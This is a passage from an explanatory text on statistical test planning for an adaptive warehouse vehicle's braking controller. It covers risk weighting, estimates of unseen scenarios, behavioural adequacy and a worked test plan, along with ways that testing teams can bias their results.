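Exposure is how often a case occurs in use, and severity is how much harm a failure would cause. Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, use both to distribute tests of self-driving vehicles. For a case that has passed *t* tests without a failure, they estimate:

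failure probability = 1 ÷ (2 + *t*)

This formula, known as Laplace's rule of succession, assumes at the start that every failure rate from 0% to 100% is equally probable. The estimate is 50% before any tests and 11% after seven passes. The 11% is lower than the 35% above because it is an average over the possible failure rates, whereas 35% is a cautious upper limit.

The total risk is then:

risk = sum over all cases of exposure × severity × failure probability

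Suppose 1% of the vehicle's drives include a change to ice, and a failure in one of those drives is 100 times as harmful as a failure in any other. If 100 tests match the proportions of actual use, one includes the change and 99 do not. If all of them pass, the estimated risk is 0.34. If 50 tests include the change instead, and all 100 still pass, the estimated risk is 0.038, about a ninth as high.

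Haensel and colleagues also update the exposure figures with data from vehicles in use. If the warehouse opens another cold store and the share of drives with a change to ice rises from 1% to 5%, the estimated risk roughly triples, although the vehicle is the same. The team can then run enough extra tests to bring the risk back below a fixed limit, or run a fixed number of extra tests where they reduce the risk most.

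The risk figure depends on how the team divides up the cases. A case with 98 passes has an estimated failure probability of 1%. If the team splits it into two equally common cases with 49 passes each, the estimate for each is about 2%, and their combined contribution to the risk doubles without any new evidence. Severity is also a judgement, so the figures are more useful for ranking cases than for declaring a vehicle safe.

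### Estimating how much is still unseen

The practitioners who drive until the vehicle keeps behaving as expected could also measure how often drives still bring something new. Suppose the team assigns each of 1,000 trial drives to one scenario type, and 40 of the types occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is:

chance that the next drive brings a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ drives = 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4%

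To see why, imagine shuffling the 1,000 drives and looking at the last one. Its type would be new only if none of the other 999 drives shared it. This is true of 40 drives, so the chance is 40 in 1,000.

The formula that Bhardwaj borrowed from ecologists instead estimates how many types are missing. If another 20 types occurred exactly twice, the formula would give 40² ÷ (2 × 20) = 40 unseen types. Together, these would account for about 4% of drives, so each would occur in roughly one drive in 1,000.

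Neither estimate measures how dangerous the unseen types are. Both also assume that future drives resemble past ones, so 1,000 summer drives can't show how many new types winter will add. Even an estimate of zero doesn't prove that the list is complete. The Good–Turing estimate is 0% whenever no type occurs exactly once, but a type found in one drive in 10,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 drives.

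The result also depends on how finely the team divides drives into types, so the definitions should match those in its list of test cases.

### Whether the tests reveal the system's behaviour

Another approach is to ask how much someone could learn about the system from its tests. Elaine Weyuker proposed this in 1983, and Fraser and Walkinshaw (2015) turned it into a practical measure in *Assessing and generating test sets in terms of behavioural adequacy*. A test set is behaviourally adequate if a model inferred from its inputs and outputs can accurately predict what the system does in other cases.

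To calculate a score, a tester divides the tests into groups, sets one group aside and uses machine learning to infer a model of the system from the rest. The tester then compares the model's predictions with the system's actual outputs for the group set aside, repeats the process for each group and averages the results.

One example program assigns people to weight categories based on their height and weight. Five tests covered every branch and path but missed a fault that classed some people of normal weight as overweight. The model inferred from those tests did not use weight at all, and the adequacy score was 0.

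A high score can also be misleading. A set of 76 tests that included only people who were underweight or of normal weight scored 0.97, but covered just 40% of the branches. The model predicted well because the tests used to check it left out the same cases. Another set covered every branch but scored lower, at 0.89. Fraser and Walkinshaw therefore report code coverage and behavioural adequacy together.

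Fraser and Walkinshaw generated test sets for 18 Java programs. In all 18, sets generated for both measures tended to detect more inserted faults than sets generated for branch coverage alone. When the branch-coverage sets were given random tests to make them similar in size, the sets generated for both measures still did better in 16 programs, though sometimes only slightly. Fraser and Walkinshaw had chosen settings that performed well in an earlier part of the study, which favours their method.

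The adequacy score alone was a poor predictor of the mutation score, with a correlation of −0.18 for programs that output categories and 0.02 for those that output numbers. After the researchers left out three programs with easily detected faults, the correlations rose to 0.59 and 0.21. Because they excluded these programs after seeing the results, the higher figures need confirmation on other programs.

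For the braking controller, the inferred model would have to predict the mode and stopping distance from the floor, speed and recent stops. If the team tests each floor only after the grip estimate has settled, a model that always predicts cautious mode on ice would score perfectly but be wrong about the first stop on ice after a dry floor. Adding a few runs with unsettled estimates would lower the score and show the team that it needs more such runs.

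An accurate model can also predict faulty behaviour. If the vehicle always stops too late on ice, the tests may allow the model to predict its stopping distance exactly, but the team still needs an oracle to judge whether that distance is safe.

### A procedure for the warehouse vehicle

The team can combine these methods in six steps.

1. List the adaptation episodes. The 24 floor changes, the adaptation rules and the six easily missed cases provide a start. Accident reports and warehouse workers can supply more.
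2. Rank the episodes by severity and exposure.
3. Set an acceptable failure rate and a number of runs for each episode before testing begins.
4. Run the tests, and measure both coverage and the share of inserted faults that the oracle detects.
5. Examine the gaps, including interrupted runs and new types of scenario from trial drives.
6. Stop or continue according to rules written in advance.

Part of the plan might look like this. The number of runs is the number of consecutive passes needed for 95% confidence.

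| Episode | Possible harm | Share of drives | Failure limit | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry to icy, estimate settled | serious injury | 1% | 1% | 299 |
| Oily to icy, estimate unsettled | serious injury | 0.2% | 1% | 299 |
| Alternating dry and icy stops | damaged load | 2% | 5% | 59 |
| Return to a wet floor after ice | delay | 5% | 10% | 29 |

The plan takes 686 runs, two fewer than the 688 random runs discussed earlier. The random runs would have included about seven changes from dry to icy and one or two from oily to icy.

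The team first checks the oracle by making two faulty controllers, one that never switches to cautious mode and one that switches two stops late. Checking the mode after ten stops detects only the first fault, so the team adds a check of the stopping distance at every stop, which detects both.

An oracle that misses some failures also weakens the statistical evidence. If it detects only half of them, 299 passes support a limit of about 2% on the actual failure rate, rather than 1%. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, passes provide no evidence about how often that kind occurs.

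With the better oracle, the original controller soon fails. The vehicle reaches the ice with an estimate of 0.8, brakes in normal mode and hits the test dummy. The team changes the controller so that the vehicle slows down at the cold-store door and stays slow until it has made two stops inside. This is a new version, so the team repeats the affected tests. Suppose all 686 runs now pass.

Before accepting the result, the team should work out what a 1% failure rate would mean in use. If the fleet makes 1,000 drives a day, ten include the change from dry to icy. If a person is close enough to be hit in one of every 100 of those drives, a 1% failure rate would allow a collision about every three years. Reducing the limit to 0.1% would take nearly 3,000 consecutive passes. The team might run most of them in a simulator, or lower the speed further to make a collision less severe.

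Each of the four limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%. To keep that chance to at most 5%, the team could allow 1.25% for each limit. The two most dangerous episodes would then need 437 runs each instead of 299.

The last gap concerns unseen cases. If the team had set a limit of 1% for new types, and 40 types appear exactly once in 1,000 trial drives, it has to keep testing. It doesn't necessarily have to keep every vehicle out of service in the meantime. Song and colleagues list release under restricted operating conditions, further testing and redesign among the possible decisions. The team could allow the vehicles into dry aisles and have a person supervise every drive in the cold store.

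### Where the procedure can fail

All 686 runs could pass even if the camera network misses workers in hoods, because the test dummy has no hood. Trial drives won't reveal the problem either if the team's scenario types leave out clothing. The team can reduce this risk by having people review recordings from a separate camera and asking cold-store workers to suggest situations missing from the list. It can also set aside time for testers to try whatever they think might cause trouble. If any of this reveals a new case, the team adds it to the list and sets a number of runs for it.

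Biased sampling can invalidate the calculations even when the list is good. Mandrioli and Maggio illustrated this in their video experiment by leaving out one picture resolution while keeping both higher and lower ones. With one compression strategy, the worst average excess in frame size was 25,153 bytes without that resolution and 35,190 bytes with it. Likewise, a warehouse team that tests only empty and fully loaded vehicles can't assume that half-loaded ones will behave somewhere in between.

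Discarded runs can introduce bias too. Song and colleagues report that faults in the software, hardware or their integration often interrupt tests, forcing engineers to restart them. Suppose the team completes 299 passes on ice but has discarded ten runs in which the brake unit restarted. If those ten would have ended in collisions, the failure rate was about 3%, not below 1%. The team should count interrupted runs as failures until someone establishes what happened.

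A team under pressure can also improve its figures without improving the vehicle. It could place the dummy farther away, merge two difficult episodes into a single easy one, or change the plan after a failure. Suppose one of the 29 wet-floor runs fails. A plan that allowed one failure from the start would require 46 runs, so the team might add 17 more. But the original plan would have accepted the controller if all 29 runs had passed, so the controller now has two chances to be accepted. This raises the probability of accepting a controller with a 10% failure rate from 4.7% to 7.2%.

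To prevent this, someone outside the development team can draw the distances and speeds at random and keep some scenarios secret until the final tests. The team should record every change to the list, the limits and the number of runs, along with the results known at the time. If developers have used the secret scenarios to fix the vehicle, the next version should be tested on new ones.
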